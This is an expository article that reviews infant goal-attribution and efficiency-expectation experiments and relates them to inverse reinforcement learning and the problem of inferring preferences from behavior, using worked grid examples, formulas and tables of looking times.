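# What infant goal attribution research implies for inferring human preferences from behavior

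## Goals, preferences and how they are studied

Goal attribution means inferring from an agent's behavior what the agent is trying to bring about. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot, or a shape in a cartoon. Developmental psychologists study goal attribution in infants, often in the first year of life, by showing them short films or live scenes and timing how long they look. Economists and computer scientists work on the related problem of estimating what people value from records of their choices. Both groups face the same difficulty, which is that a given behavior usually fits several explanations of its purpose.

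Suppose a film shows a small figure that moves up to a wall, jumps over it, lands on the far side and touches a ball. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a similar film in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to get to a large circle. The figure's movement is consistent with several goals. Most adults would say that it wants the ball, but it may just like jumping and have happened to land where the ball was. It could even be trying to avoid the ball, if it is very bad at avoiding things. This last explanation sounds silly, but it is surprisingly hard to say why, since nothing in the movement contradicts it.

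### What the words mean

A *goal* is the outcome that a particular action is meant to bring about. On the first reading of the film, the goal of the jump is to touch the ball. This definition can be hard to apply because goals nest inside one another. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and any of these may be a step toward a further goal, such as having a drink. Touching the ball could likewise be a step toward throwing it.

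A *preference* is a lasting ranking of outcomes that shows across many choices and situations. An agent's goal often matches its preference, but the two can differ. Suppose the scene also contains a cone, sealed inside a glass box. The figure prefers the cone to the ball but cannot reach it, so it jumps the wall and touches the ball. Its goal is the ball even though it prefers the cone. An observer who concludes that the figure "prefers balls" will wrongly expect it to choose the ball again once someone opens the box.

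The same difficulty is clearer when a scene contains only one object. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed infants a red block approaching the only object on the screen, and then a second object appeared. The block's approach can be evidence of a goal, but it is poor evidence of a preference ranking because the block had nothing else to choose.

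A *constraint* is a fact about the situation, such as the wall, that limits what the agent can do or makes some actions take more effort than others. A *belief* is what the agent takes the situation to be, and it matters separately from the constraint only when it is false. For example, if the wall is a projection that anyone could walk through, a figure that believes it is real will still jump. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates the difference with the old joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a future state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state of the chicken's mind. As long as the chicken sees the road correctly, both answers lead to the same predictions, so an observer can reason about goals and constraints without attributing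 any desires or beliefs. The word "goal" does not specify which kind of explanation an infant uses.

A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how much an agent values it. The word "reward" comes from research on learning by trial and error and doesn't imply that anyone gives the agent anything. From a ranking, an observer could learn only that the figure prefers touching the ball to not touching it. To predict whether the figure would still cross a wall twice as high to reach the ball, the observer needs to know how strong that preference is, which a reward function includes.

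The last term is the *planner*, the process, good or bad, that turns an agent's rewards and beliefs into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term for a function that takes in a reward function and returns a way of behaving, so the planner includes all of a person's competence and biases. The silly reading of the film, that the figure dislikes the ball and has a terrible planner, would be difficult to state without this term.

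### Timing an infant's gaze

A nine-month-old cannot say what the figure's goal is, so researchers rely on *violation of expectation*, a method that treats longer looking at an event as a sign that the infant did not expect it. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) explain the logic with an example very similar to the wall and the ball.

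First, the infant repeatedly watches the figure jump over the wall and touch the ball. In a *habituation* procedure, the repetitions continue until the infant's looking has dropped by a set amount, so infants whose looking drops sooner see fewer of them, while in a *familiarization* procedure every infant sees the same number. In both, each showing ends when the infant has looked away for a set time, typically two seconds, or when the showing reaches a maximum length.

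The infant then sees two test events without the wall. In one, the figure goes straight to the ball, and in the other it repeats its earlier jump, although there is nothing to jump over. Half the infants see the straight path first and half see the jump first, so that tiredness does not bias the comparison. The measure is the number of seconds the infant looks at the unexpected event minus the number of seconds it looks at the expected one.

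Researchers label events "expected" or "unexpected" based on a hypothesis about what infants think. If infants think that the figure wants the ball and that agents take the most efficient route their situation allows (the efficiency assumption), then a jump over empty floor is unexpected. But an infant who had concluded that the figure likes jumping should find the same jump ordinary.

Researchers make the unexpected event the one the infant has already seen many times because infants also look longer at things that are visually new, such as a change of color, shape or motion. If the unexpected event were also visually new, longer looking could reflect either surprise or novelty. The jump follows a path the infant has watched until bored, while the straight approach is new. An infant who responds only to visual novelty should therefore look longer at the straight approach, which is the opposite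 of what the hypothesis predicts. Kunin and colleagues point out that the subtraction probably understates the effect of surprise, since the novelty of the expected event makes infants look longer at it. They also measure this novelty effect separately, as looking at the expected event minus looking at the last repetition before the test.

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe a second well-known design that uses the same device. An experimenter repeatedly reaches for a ball and ignores a bear beside it. The toys then trade places, and the experimenter either reaches to the new place for the ball or repeats the old movement and reaches the bear. Here too, an infant who has attributed a goal should be surprised by the event that preserves the familiar movement. Researchers can't use this device for some topics. In a test of whether infants expect unsupported objects to fall, a ball that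 hovers past the end of a platform is always a new sight, so researchers instead try to make the expected event equally new.

Infants might still look longer at a jump just because it is more fun to watch than a straight line. A *control condition* tests this possibility. A separate group of infants first sees the identical jump with no wall in the way, and then the same test events. For them the jump was never a sensible way to reach the ball, so seeing it again at test should not violate any expectation. If they look longer at it anyway, the cause is in the test films. If only the infants who saw the wall look longer, the cause must be the wall, because nothing else differed between the groups. Hernik and Southgate used a control of this kind, in which the block followed a curved path even though there was no obstacle.

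Critics of the method point out that a control rules out only the alternative explanations it was designed to test. For example, an infant might have learned that walls and jumps go together, without thinking about goals, and noticed at test that one of them was missing. The no-wall control would not rule this out. Critics also point out that samples tend to be small. Hernik and Southgate had sixteen infants in each group of their first experiment and excluded nineteen others, more than half of them because they fussed or did not finish.

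### The machine's version

Computer scientists usually write the problem down as a *Markov decision process*, which is a compact description of an agent acting in a world over time. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives the value to the agent of taking each action in each state. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for behaving: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

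$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The film is easy to describe in these terms. In a simple version, the figure starts on square 1 of a row of five, with the wall on square 3 and the ball on square 5. The figure can stay put, step one square or leap two, and it touches the ball once it reaches square 4. The state is the figure's square plus anything else that affects what happens next or what it is worth, such as whether the wall is up. The transitions include the constraint that a step into the wall leaves the figure where it is. If touching the ball adds 10, a step subtracts 1, a leap subtracts 3 and there is no discounting, then a step followed by a leap earns 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. Staying put earns nothing, so a competent planner jumps the wall. Without the wall, three steps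 earn 7 and any route with a leap still earns 6, so the same planner walks.

Planning means finding a policy given the rewards and the transitions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead estimates a reward function from observed behavior. Ng and Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the case where the observed behavior is optimal. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the problem is difficult because a log of behavior contains states, actions and the states that followed, but never rewards. Economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using what they called dynamic discrete choice models. Kang proves that the standard versions of these models and of inverse reinforcement learning are mathematically the same.

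Learning what people want, rather than only copying what they do, helps a system choose well when circumstances change. If the wall is removed, a system that has learned only to reproduce the jump can still only jump, but one that has learned what the ball is worth can work out that walking is now better. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish inferring preferences from merely summarizing behavior. In one of its examples, a team estimated what Danish car buyers want under a very high tax on new cars, to predict what they would do under tax rates that Denmark had hardly ever tried. In another, a team estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

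### Why the inference needs an assumption

The three readings of the film can now be written as pairs, each with a reward function and a planner.

| Reading | Rewards | Planner picks | Wall up | Wall gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the ball | ball +10, step −1, leap −3 | highest total | steps, leaps, touches ball | walks to ball |
| It likes jumping | first leap +10, step −1 | highest total | steps, leaps, touches ball | leaps at once, stops short of ball |
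| It was trying to avoid the ball | ball −10, step +1, leap +3 | lowest total | steps, leaps, touches ball | walks to ball |

With the wall up, all three produce the same film. Removing the wall separates the figure that likes jumping from the other two, which is why the infant experiments change the scene before the test. But it cannot separate the first row from the last. The last row reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner minimize reward instead of maximizing it, and these two changes cancel out in every scene. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in general, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

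An observer who settles on one interpretation of the film must therefore rely on an assumption that the film doesn't supply. An assumption that makes a learner favor some explanations over others that fit the data equally well is called an *inductive bias*. The term is neutral. Csibra and Gergely compare goal attribution to vision, where countless arrangements of objects could cast the same image on the retina. The visual system assumes, for example, that light comes from above, and uses this to tell bumps from hollows by their shading. This assumption works outdoors, but it misleads when the lamp is on the floor and doesn't help when light comes from all directions.

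Csibra and Gergely then describe other assumptions that might serve the same purpose for actions. An observer could assume that an action aims at whatever similar actions have produced before, but this doesn't help an observer who has never seen anything jump a wall. Or the observer could assume that the agent is built like the observer and ask "what would make me do that?", but this is hard to apply when the observer is an infant who cannot jump and the agent is a figure with no legs. An observer who uses the efficiency assumption doesn't need to have seen the action before or to resemble the agent, but does need some knowledge of how walls block movement and how much effort jumping takes.

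Designers of machines have to make the choice explicitly. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behavior. The approach that Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular treats departures from the best action as random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann write the general requirement in one line. The probability of seeing a policy $\pi$ from an agent with reward function $R$ is

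$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

where the sum runs over possible planners $p$. The term $P(p)$ is a *rationality prior*: how likely the observer thought each kind of planner was before seeing any behavior. Until someone supplies it, the left-hand side has no value. Put nearly all the weight on planners that seek high totals, and the figure wants the ball. Put it on planners that seek low ones, and the same film becomes strong evidence that the figure cannot stand it.

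## What infants learn from seeing someone choose one object over another

Researchers can test what infants assume about an action by showing them one that has two equally good explanations. For example, a person who repeatedly reaches for a teddy bear on the left may want the bear, or may want whatever is on the left. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward designed an experiment around this ambiguity, and much of the research on how infants understand other people's choices builds on it.

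### A hand, a bear and a ball

Woodward's experiment introduced the design in which an infant watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a ball and a bear, which then swap places. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) reports that the hand grasped the toy and held still for as long as the infant kept looking, and that a screen hid the swap. In the test, the hand took either a new path to the same toy or the old path to the other toy.

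Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly, and Woodward found it again at six months. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) replaced the hand with an animated fish, and their nine-month-olds also looked longer when the fish went to the new target. Differences in looking time in these experiments are often only a few seconds.

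Woodward also tested infants with inanimate objects in place of the hand. Nine-month-olds who saw an arm-sized object touch the toy did not show the pattern, and neither did six-month-olds who saw an object with digits close around the toy. If the hand had only drawn infants' attention to the toy and made them remember it, the inanimate objects should have produced the same pattern. Woodward argued in a later review that neither repeated contact nor attention to the toy readily explains the results.

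Infants encoded the reach by its object rather than its path, so they treated a reach for the ball as a different action even though the arm moved exactly as before. It doesn't follow that they thought the person liked bears or would want one later.

Woodward also concluded that infants first attribute goals to familiar actions, such as grasping, and gradually add others. When a person did something less familiar, lowering the back of a hand onto the toy, six- and nine-month-olds showed no sign of attributing a goal. Király and colleagues objected that nothing happened after the hand touched the toy. When they repeated the experiment with a visible effect on the toy, young infants did attribute a goal. Infants can even attribute goals to a mechanical claw. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, how long infants looked after a claw changed targets depended on whether the claw had earlier caused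 a good or a bad outcome for someone.

Király and colleagues also offer a more modest explanation of the original result. By six months an infant has seen many hands pick things up and carry them off, so a grasp leads the infant to expect that hand and that toy together somewhere else. When the hand reaches for the old toy in its new place, infants see what they expected, and they look less because it completes a familiar sequence. This may well explain part of the result for hands, but it can't explain all the findings, since Daum's fish only poked its target and never carried anything.

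### When the effect fails to appear

In Woodward's two test events, the hand reaches either for the new toy along the old path or for the old toy along the new path. Comparing them therefore cannot show how much toy and path each contribute to infants' looking time. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, separated the two by showing 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of old or new toy and old or new path. If infants encode the toy, they should look longer whenever the hand goes to the new one, whichever path it takes.

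They did not. In Woodward's two events, infants looked for an average of 5.7 seconds at the new toy on the old path and 5.3 seconds at the old toy on a new path. The other two combinations averaged 5.5 and 5.8 seconds. These averages leave out five infants who had reached the limit of twenty repetitions. Path had no effect on total looking either, but it did affect where on the screen infants looked. In the first second, they tended to look at the side they had got used to. When the hand took its usual path, they spent more of their time looking at that side, regardless of which toy was there.

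Sirois and colleagues had also recorded the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort, and seven teams analyzed the same recordings with their own methods. Two teams found no significant effects. The other five reported effects but disagreed about which ones, partly because they chose different moments as a baseline and discarded different trials. The pupil data therefore can't settle whether the goal interpretation is right.

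Sirois and colleagues' procedure differed from Woodward's in ways that might explain their result. The hand started midway between the toys, while Woodward's came from one side. Infants saw each test event once instead of three times. The toys kept their original positions in two of the four test events and were swapped in the other two, so they could change places from one event to the next, which gave a nine-month-old more to keep track of. Sirois and colleagues checked whether the first test event alone gave a clearer answer, and it didn't, but because infants were split by which of the four events they saw first, that check compared groups of only seven or eight.

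Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the failure to find the effect with thirty infants. Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, calculated that 32 infants give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of average size for infant looking-time studies. Thirty should usually have been enough, unless the published average is too high. Several laboratories have also reported positive results, some with hands and some with boxes, blocks or fish. The effect seems likely to be real for displays close to the original, and to depend more on the details of the display than summaries of the field suggest.

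It is also unclear what infants expect before the hand arrives. Cannon and Woodward (2012) stopped the hand partway and found that infants looked ahead to the toy it had grasped before. Sirois and colleagues point to a later study from several laboratories (Ganglmayer et al., 2019) in which infants seemed to anticipate the hand's path instead. One of its experiments, a direct replication of Cannon and Woodward's, did not reproduce their finding.

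Daum and colleagues' fish experiment may explain the conflict. The fish swam under a round cover and stayed hidden for almost a second, so the researchers could record where infants looked for it to come out. The same infants who later looked longer at the new target did not use the target to predict where the fish would come out. If anything, they looked toward the old location. In a follow-up with a wider range of ages, predictions and looking times agreed only after the third birthday. Daum and colleagues suggest that infants have to predict quickly and with incomplete information, whereas they look longer after they have seen the whole action.

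If this reply is right, the looking-time result still holds but shows less about what infants expect. A nine-month-old may recognize that a finished reach went to the wrong toy without having predicted, while the arm was moving, where it would go. "Expectation" in these experiments may therefore mean something weaker than prediction.

### An object or a place

An infant who watches the place rather than the toy isn't necessarily missing the point. Someone who walks up a hill is usually after the top, whatever happens to be standing there. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, argue that Woodward's repeated reaches give no reason to prefer one reading over the other. The odds of the two readings after watching can be written as

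$$\frac{P(\text{object} \mid \text{reaches})}{P(\text{place} \mid \text{reaches})} = \frac{P(\text{reaches} \mid \text{object})}{P(\text{reaches} \mid \text{place})} \times \frac{P(\text{object})}{P(\text{place})}.$$

A person who wants the bear and a person who wants the left side would make the same reach every time, so the first fraction on the right equals 1, and fourteen reaches leave the odds unchanged. If six-month-olds assume the person wants the bear, that assumption must come from the last fraction, which is an inductive bias about what reaches are for.

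Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things, usually look equally at both test events. One explanation is that infants don't see reaching as aimed at anything until they can do it themselves. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, review the best-known evidence for this. Three-month-olds wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up Velcro toys. Afterwards they expected an actor in the same mittens to keep reaching for the same toy, but infants who had only watched someone else use the mittens did not.

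Woo and colleagues proposed instead that three-month-olds see a reach as having a goal but have no bias toward thinking the goal is an object or a place. If so, seeing reaches that distinguish the object from its location should be enough for them to learn which one is the goal. In every version, the toys changed color and a bell rang when the hand touched them, to make the effect of the action obvious. The last two columns give the average looking time at test.

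| What infants watched first | Contact with a new object | Contact at a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object, always in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reaches for one object, in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reaches to one place, for two objects | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| The same, but the actor moves before the test, so every path is new | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| The back of a hand falling on one object, in two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

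After ambiguous reaches, infants had no expectation. After seeing the actor follow an object from place to place, they looked longer when he reached for a different object. After seeing him return to one place, they looked longer when he went somewhere else. The version with new paths matters because infants could otherwise have learned an arm movement instead of a place. The falling-hand version tested whether they had only noted which toy lit up. In that version the actor also looked away and his arm dropped passively, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

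The groups were small, with 20 infants in the first experiment and 24 in each of the others, but Woo and colleagues registered their methods and analyses in advance. Looking times in the first row are much longer because the first experiment took place in a laboratory and the rest over video calls. The results fit the proposal that older infants have learned from experience that reaches are mostly for objects, but this remains a guess because the experiments did not follow infants as they grew.

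### What was left on the table

An infant who encodes the bear as the goal may or may not also think that the person prefers bears, depending partly on the role of the ball. In 2005, Luo and Baillargeon removed the rival object. Infants of five and a half months watched a self-propelled box approach the only object on the stage. When a second object appeared at test, they looked equally long whichever one the box approached. Later experiments with infants between about three and twelve months gave similar results. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, removing the rival object reversed the pattern, and infants looked longer at the choice that was consistent with what they had seen.

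Luo and Baillargeon argue that infants do attribute a goal to the box but can't use it to predict what the box will do, because they have no evidence of whether it prefers the old object to the new one. Hernik and Southgate found this implausible. If one person chased another into a crowd, this account implies that an observer would have to stop predicting the pursuer's actions until they knew how the pursuer felt about everyone in the crowd.

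They proposed that infants never attribute a goal, because a straight approach to a lone object offers little sign of one. If so, adding another sign of a goal to the film should help. It shouldn't help if infants instead lack information about preferences, because they would still have none about the new object.

Hernik and Southgate had their red block make a detour around a wall to reach the lone object. Nine-month-olds then looked for an average of 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. With no wall, the averages were 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, which is not a reliable difference. Infants might also have seen the wall itself as an option the block had rejected, so another group saw the same wide detour around a wall too short to require it. That group's averages, 7.6 and 9.7 seconds, did not differ reliably either. The evidence is consistent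 but not overwhelming, since in the combined analysis of these small groups, the comparisons with the two control groups gave p-values of 0.038 and 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

If Hernik and Southgate are right, infants can expect an agent to pursue the same goal in a new situation without knowing how the agent ranks the options there. Their longer look at a new toy would then not, by itself, be evidence that they attribute preferences. Seeing the agent reject an alternative would instead help infants by making it clear that the action had a target.

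It is also unclear what infants infer from the rejection. A person who takes the bear and leaves the ball may want the bear or dislike the ball. Feiman and colleagues tested the two possibilities separately and found that infants tracked what an actor approached but not what she avoided. An observer like this learns much less from the refused object than from the chosen one.

Toddlers seem to take account of what a person leaves behind. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, had an adult take five toys of one kind from a box of two kinds. Suppose she takes five frogs from a large box of frogs and ducks. If 18% of the toys are frogs, the chance of drawing five in a row at random is 0.18⁵, or about 1 in 5,300, while a person who wants frogs would do it every time. If 82% are frogs, the chance of drawing five at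 random is 0.82⁵, or 37%. Taking five frogs is therefore strong evidence of a preference when few of the toys are frogs, but very weak evidence when most of them are.

Preschoolers and 20-month-olds inferred that she preferred the kind of toy she had taken if it was rare in the box, but not if it was common. She handled the toys for as long and as cheerfully in both cases, so her apparent enjoyment could not explain the difference. A box containing only frogs would be like the lone-object film, because she could take a frog without passing over any other kind of toy.

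### Whose preference it is

According to Robson and Kuhlmeier, infants who have watched one person reach for the bear have no particular expectation about what a second person will take. If they had only learned that the bear is a desirable toy, they should expect anyone to reach for it. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* uses this difference, along with infants' different response to accidental contact, to argue that infants attribute a goal to a particular person and don't merely associate a hand with a toy. However, the evidence from changing the person is the absence of an effect, which could have other causes, such as infants being more interested in the new face than in the toys.

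Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested the idea with a task that required children to act. Fourteen- and 18-month-olds tasted crackers and raw broccoli, and nearly all of them preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both and, with some children, looked delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers. She then held out her hand and asked for some. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, which they liked themselves. The 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli.

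The older children acted on a desire they didn't share, which is more than any looking-time result shows. But their inference was easier, because the experimenter's face had already shown them which food she liked and they didn't need to work it out from her choices. Woodward's infants had only the choices to go on, though they didn't have to act on what they learned.

### Agents who contradict themselves

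In Baillargeon, Scott and Bian's (2016) account, infants expect agents to act rationally, which means both consistently and efficiently. Real people are not always consistent. If someone takes the bear four times and the ball once, their preference is harder to infer than that of Woodward's actors, who reached for the same toy on every habituation trial.

Mascaro and Kovács tested whether infants expect one person to act on conflicting goals at the same time. Nine-month-olds saw two gloved hands on a table, with a screen hiding whoever they belonged to. One hand collected three blocks, but when it reached for a fourth, the other hand grabbed its wrist. The screen then rose to show that both hands belonged to one person. Infants looked at this person for 14.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.7 seconds when the researchers had edited out the fourth block, leaving the reaching hand with no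 visible target. Apparently infants do not expect people to thwart themselves. The effect appeared only in infants who saw the conflict over the block first, perhaps because the others had already seen that both hands belonged to one person.

The same researchers found that 15-month-olds allow for a person changing her mind. An informant pointed to one box to show where a toy was hidden, then said "Oh!" and pointed to another. Infants followed the second gesture. When two different people pointed to the two boxes, infants did not favor either one. They seem to have treated conflicting gestures as an update when they came from one person and as a disagreement when they came from two. It would make sense to interpret choices in a similar way, since a person who switches from bears to balls may want something new, but this experiment tested pointing, not preference.

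Infants have more trouble with inconsistency over a series of actions. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants puppets that returned a ball to its owner and puppets that took it away. When each puppet always behaved the same way, infants preferred to look at the helper. In the next experiment, some puppets did the opposite the fifth and last time. Infants preferred the more helpful puppet in one of the planned analyses but not in the others, and they didn't look longer at the reversal, so they may not have noticed it. When the inconsistent action came first, infants no longer preferred the more helpful puppet.

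These infants were judging helpers, and the study measured which puppet they preferred to look at, so the result may not extend to someone choosing between toys. Still, a preference in the sense of a lasting ranking has to be inferred from many choices, some of which will conflict, and an observer who gives up after one exception could attribute very few preferences to real people. Older infants may handle inconsistent behavior better. In an earlier study by Shimizu and colleagues, 15- to 18-month-olds reached for the actor who had been more helpful on balance, while 6- to 12-month-olds did not.

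## The expectation that agents take the least costly route

In Hernik and Southgate's study, nine-month-olds seemed to treat a detour as a sign of a goal only when a wall made it necessary, which suggests that infants care whether a route fits its surroundings. Most of the evidence for this comes from a series of experiments that Gergely and colleagues began in 1995 with a film of a small circle jumping over a rectangle.

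### The jump and the missing wall

In the film, the two circles first seem to greet each other, as the large one swells and shrinks back and the small one does the same. In Wik's (2021) account in *Teleological Stance*, a thesis that reviews this research, the small circle then approaches, stops at the rectangle and returns to its starting point. It sets off again, jumps over the rectangle and touches the large circle. Adults who saw the film immediately described the jump as a way of getting to the large circle, although neither shape looked human.

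Twelve-month-olds watched the small circle jump over the rectangle until their looking time dropped. The rectangle then disappeared, and the circle either repeated its jump over empty space or took the straight path that was now open. Gergely reports in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that infants looked significantly longer at the jump. Their looking time did not recover at all when the circle took the straight path, although they had never seen it do so before.

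The control group saw the same jump, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. In the test, these infants looked equally long at the two events. Moving the rectangle was a better control than leaving it out, because infants who had only learned to associate the rectangle with jumping should have reacted the same way in both groups. The infants could still have learned a narrower association, such as that the circle jumps when the rectangle is in front of it.

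Surprisingly, the control group didn't look longer at the straight path, even though it was newer to them. Gergely's explanation is that these infants had watched the circle pass up an obviously better route, so they couldn't make sense of the jump as a way of reaching anything and had no idea what the circle would do next. But a group too small to reveal a modest preference for novelty would produce the same result.

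In *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), Csibra, Gergely and colleagues removed the greeting and the other cues that had made the small circle look alive. The circle now flew over the rectangle, and infants couldn't tell whether it had launched itself or been thrown. Nine- and 12-month-olds still looked longer when it repeated the curved path after the rectangle had gone. The control group, who had seen a rectangle with room for the circle to pass underneath, did not show this difference. Six-month-olds did not show the effect.

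Other laboratories found the same pattern with hands, puppets and people. One experiment by Woodward and Sommerville, which Csibra (2003) describes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, used two transparent boxes with a different toy in each. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one box, open it and take the toy. The toys then changed places, and infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the box that now held the toy it had taken. When the toys had instead been in front of the boxes from the start, so the hand didn't need to open a box, infants did not expect it to touch the box where that toy now was.

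Younger infants are choosier about what they treat as an agent. According to Wik, infants of six and a half months expected efficient movement from a person and from a humanoid robot, but not from a moving box. Csibra later found that infants of the same age did expect it from a box that passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. He suggests that this variation helps because it makes the box seem to have a choice.

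### Working out the missing part

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, explain these results with what they call the *teleological stance*. On their account, infants relate three things to one another: an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation. The relation holds only if the action is the most efficient way to reach the goal that the constraints allow. If $A(g, s)$ is the set of actions that would bring about goal $g$ in situation $s$, and $C(a)$ is the cost of an action $a$, the assumption can be written as

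$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A(g,s)} C(a),$$

where $a^*$ is the action that the observer expects.

The notation helps to explain why one assumption supports three kinds of inference, though nobody supposes that infants solve equations. An observer who knows the goal and the situation can work out the action, as in the 1995 experiment. If the observer knows the action and the situation instead, they can look for a goal that would make the action the most efficient one, and if they know the action and the goal, they can look for a situation that would make it the most efficient.

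The last two inferences are harder because they rarely have a single answer. Jumping over a wall is the way to reach almost anything on the far side with the least effort, and many different obstacles would justify the same jump. The observer can use efficiency to narrow down the candidates, but needs some other reason to choose among the rest.

In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003) tested both of these harder inferences. To hide the goal, they showed infants a chase in which a small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers and left the screen. A large ball that was too big for the gap went around the barriers and left in the same direction. Infants never saw the large ball catch the small one.

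One group of twelve-month-olds then saw the scene with a wider gap. They looked longer if the large ball still took its detour than if it followed the small ball through the gap. Another group saw the part of the scene that had been out of view, where the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer when the large ball went past it and away than when it caught up. Both results make sense if the infants had decided that the large ball was chasing the small one.

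One objection is that a ball going past is just more interesting than a ball stopping. Wagner and Carey (2005) raised it in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* and repeated the second test, this time controlling for the total amount of motion in the two endings and showing another group of infants the same endings after a beginning that wasn't a chase. The original result held up.

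Csibra and colleagues put a screen in front of the space that the small ball jumped over, so infants couldn't see whether there was an obstacle. When the screen was removed, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was an obstacle. An empty floor is physically possible and there is less to see in it, so the longer looking is hard to explain unless infants had expected something to be there.

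Nine-month-olds showed neither pattern, even though they pass the original test, in which the goal and the wall are both visible. They may be able to check whether an action suits a goal they can see, but not to infer a goal or obstacle they can't see.

### What "efficient" measures

In the jumping films, the most efficient route is also the shortest. The psychologist Paul Harris therefore suggested that infants might just expect things to take the shortest path. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, reply that this expectation would already involve a goal, because a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere. They add that infants also use measures besides distance.

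The evidence about effort comes from an experiment in which a rectangle crept like a worm toward a circle on the far side of a wall. Twelve-month-olds first saw it go straight through the only gap, which was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze. At test the wall had two gaps, a narrow one on the straight line to the circle and a wide one further down that required a detour. Infants looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap, so they apparently expected it to take the longer but easier route.

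A control group had first seen the rectangle squeeze through even though part of the wall was missing and an easier way around was open. These infants showed the opposite pattern. They may have decided that this rectangle likes squeezing, or that it had a good reason they had missed. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable (p < 0.01), but Csibra and Gergely only presented the study as a conference poster, and Gergely's later summary gave too little detail for Wik to calculate an effect size. The study therefore offers little support for the claim that infants weigh effort against distance.

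Csibra and Gergely propose that infants who don't yet know how much effort a movement takes use rules of thumb instead. They can compare the lengths of two paths, allowing for solid objects that block the way, or the number of steps in two sequences of actions.

These rules sometimes give the wrong answer. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, found that infants attribute goals to movements that no human body could make, as long as the movements are physically efficient. They conclude that infants probably don't get the idea of a goal from their own experience of acting, since no one has experience of making impossible movements. The finding also shows that the efficiency assumption depends heavily on knowing which actions are possible and how much effort they take. For example, an observer who doesn't realize that an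 arm can't bend around a corner will find it strange that people move things out of the way.

Another worry is that infants might not compare costs at all, but follow a simple rule such as "things go straight to their goals when nothing is in the way." That rule would explain most of the jumping results. Liu and Spelke (2017) tested this in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* by leaving a barrier in the test films, so that the agent had to jump either way.

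In one animation, a red ball with eyes and a smile heads for a blue cone. A barrier drops in front of it with a thud, and the ball backs up and leaps over. Infants first watched the ball clear tall barriers. Then a very low barrier fell, and the ball either made a low jump or repeated one of its earlier high jumps. Both jumps were curved, so a rule that agents move in straight lines would not predict one over the other. Each experiment had 20 infants.

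| | What infants watched first | Test | High jump | Low jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | High jumps over tall barriers | Low barrier in the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Experiment 2 | The same jumps, with the barriers beyond the cone | Low barrier beyond the cone | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| Experiment 3 | The same jumps, with the barriers beyond the cone | Low barrier in the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

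In the first experiment, infants looked longer at the high jump, although it was the more familiar of the two. All the jumps took the same time, so the high ones were also faster and might have been more interesting to watch. The second experiment tested this possibility and found no reliable difference in looking time.

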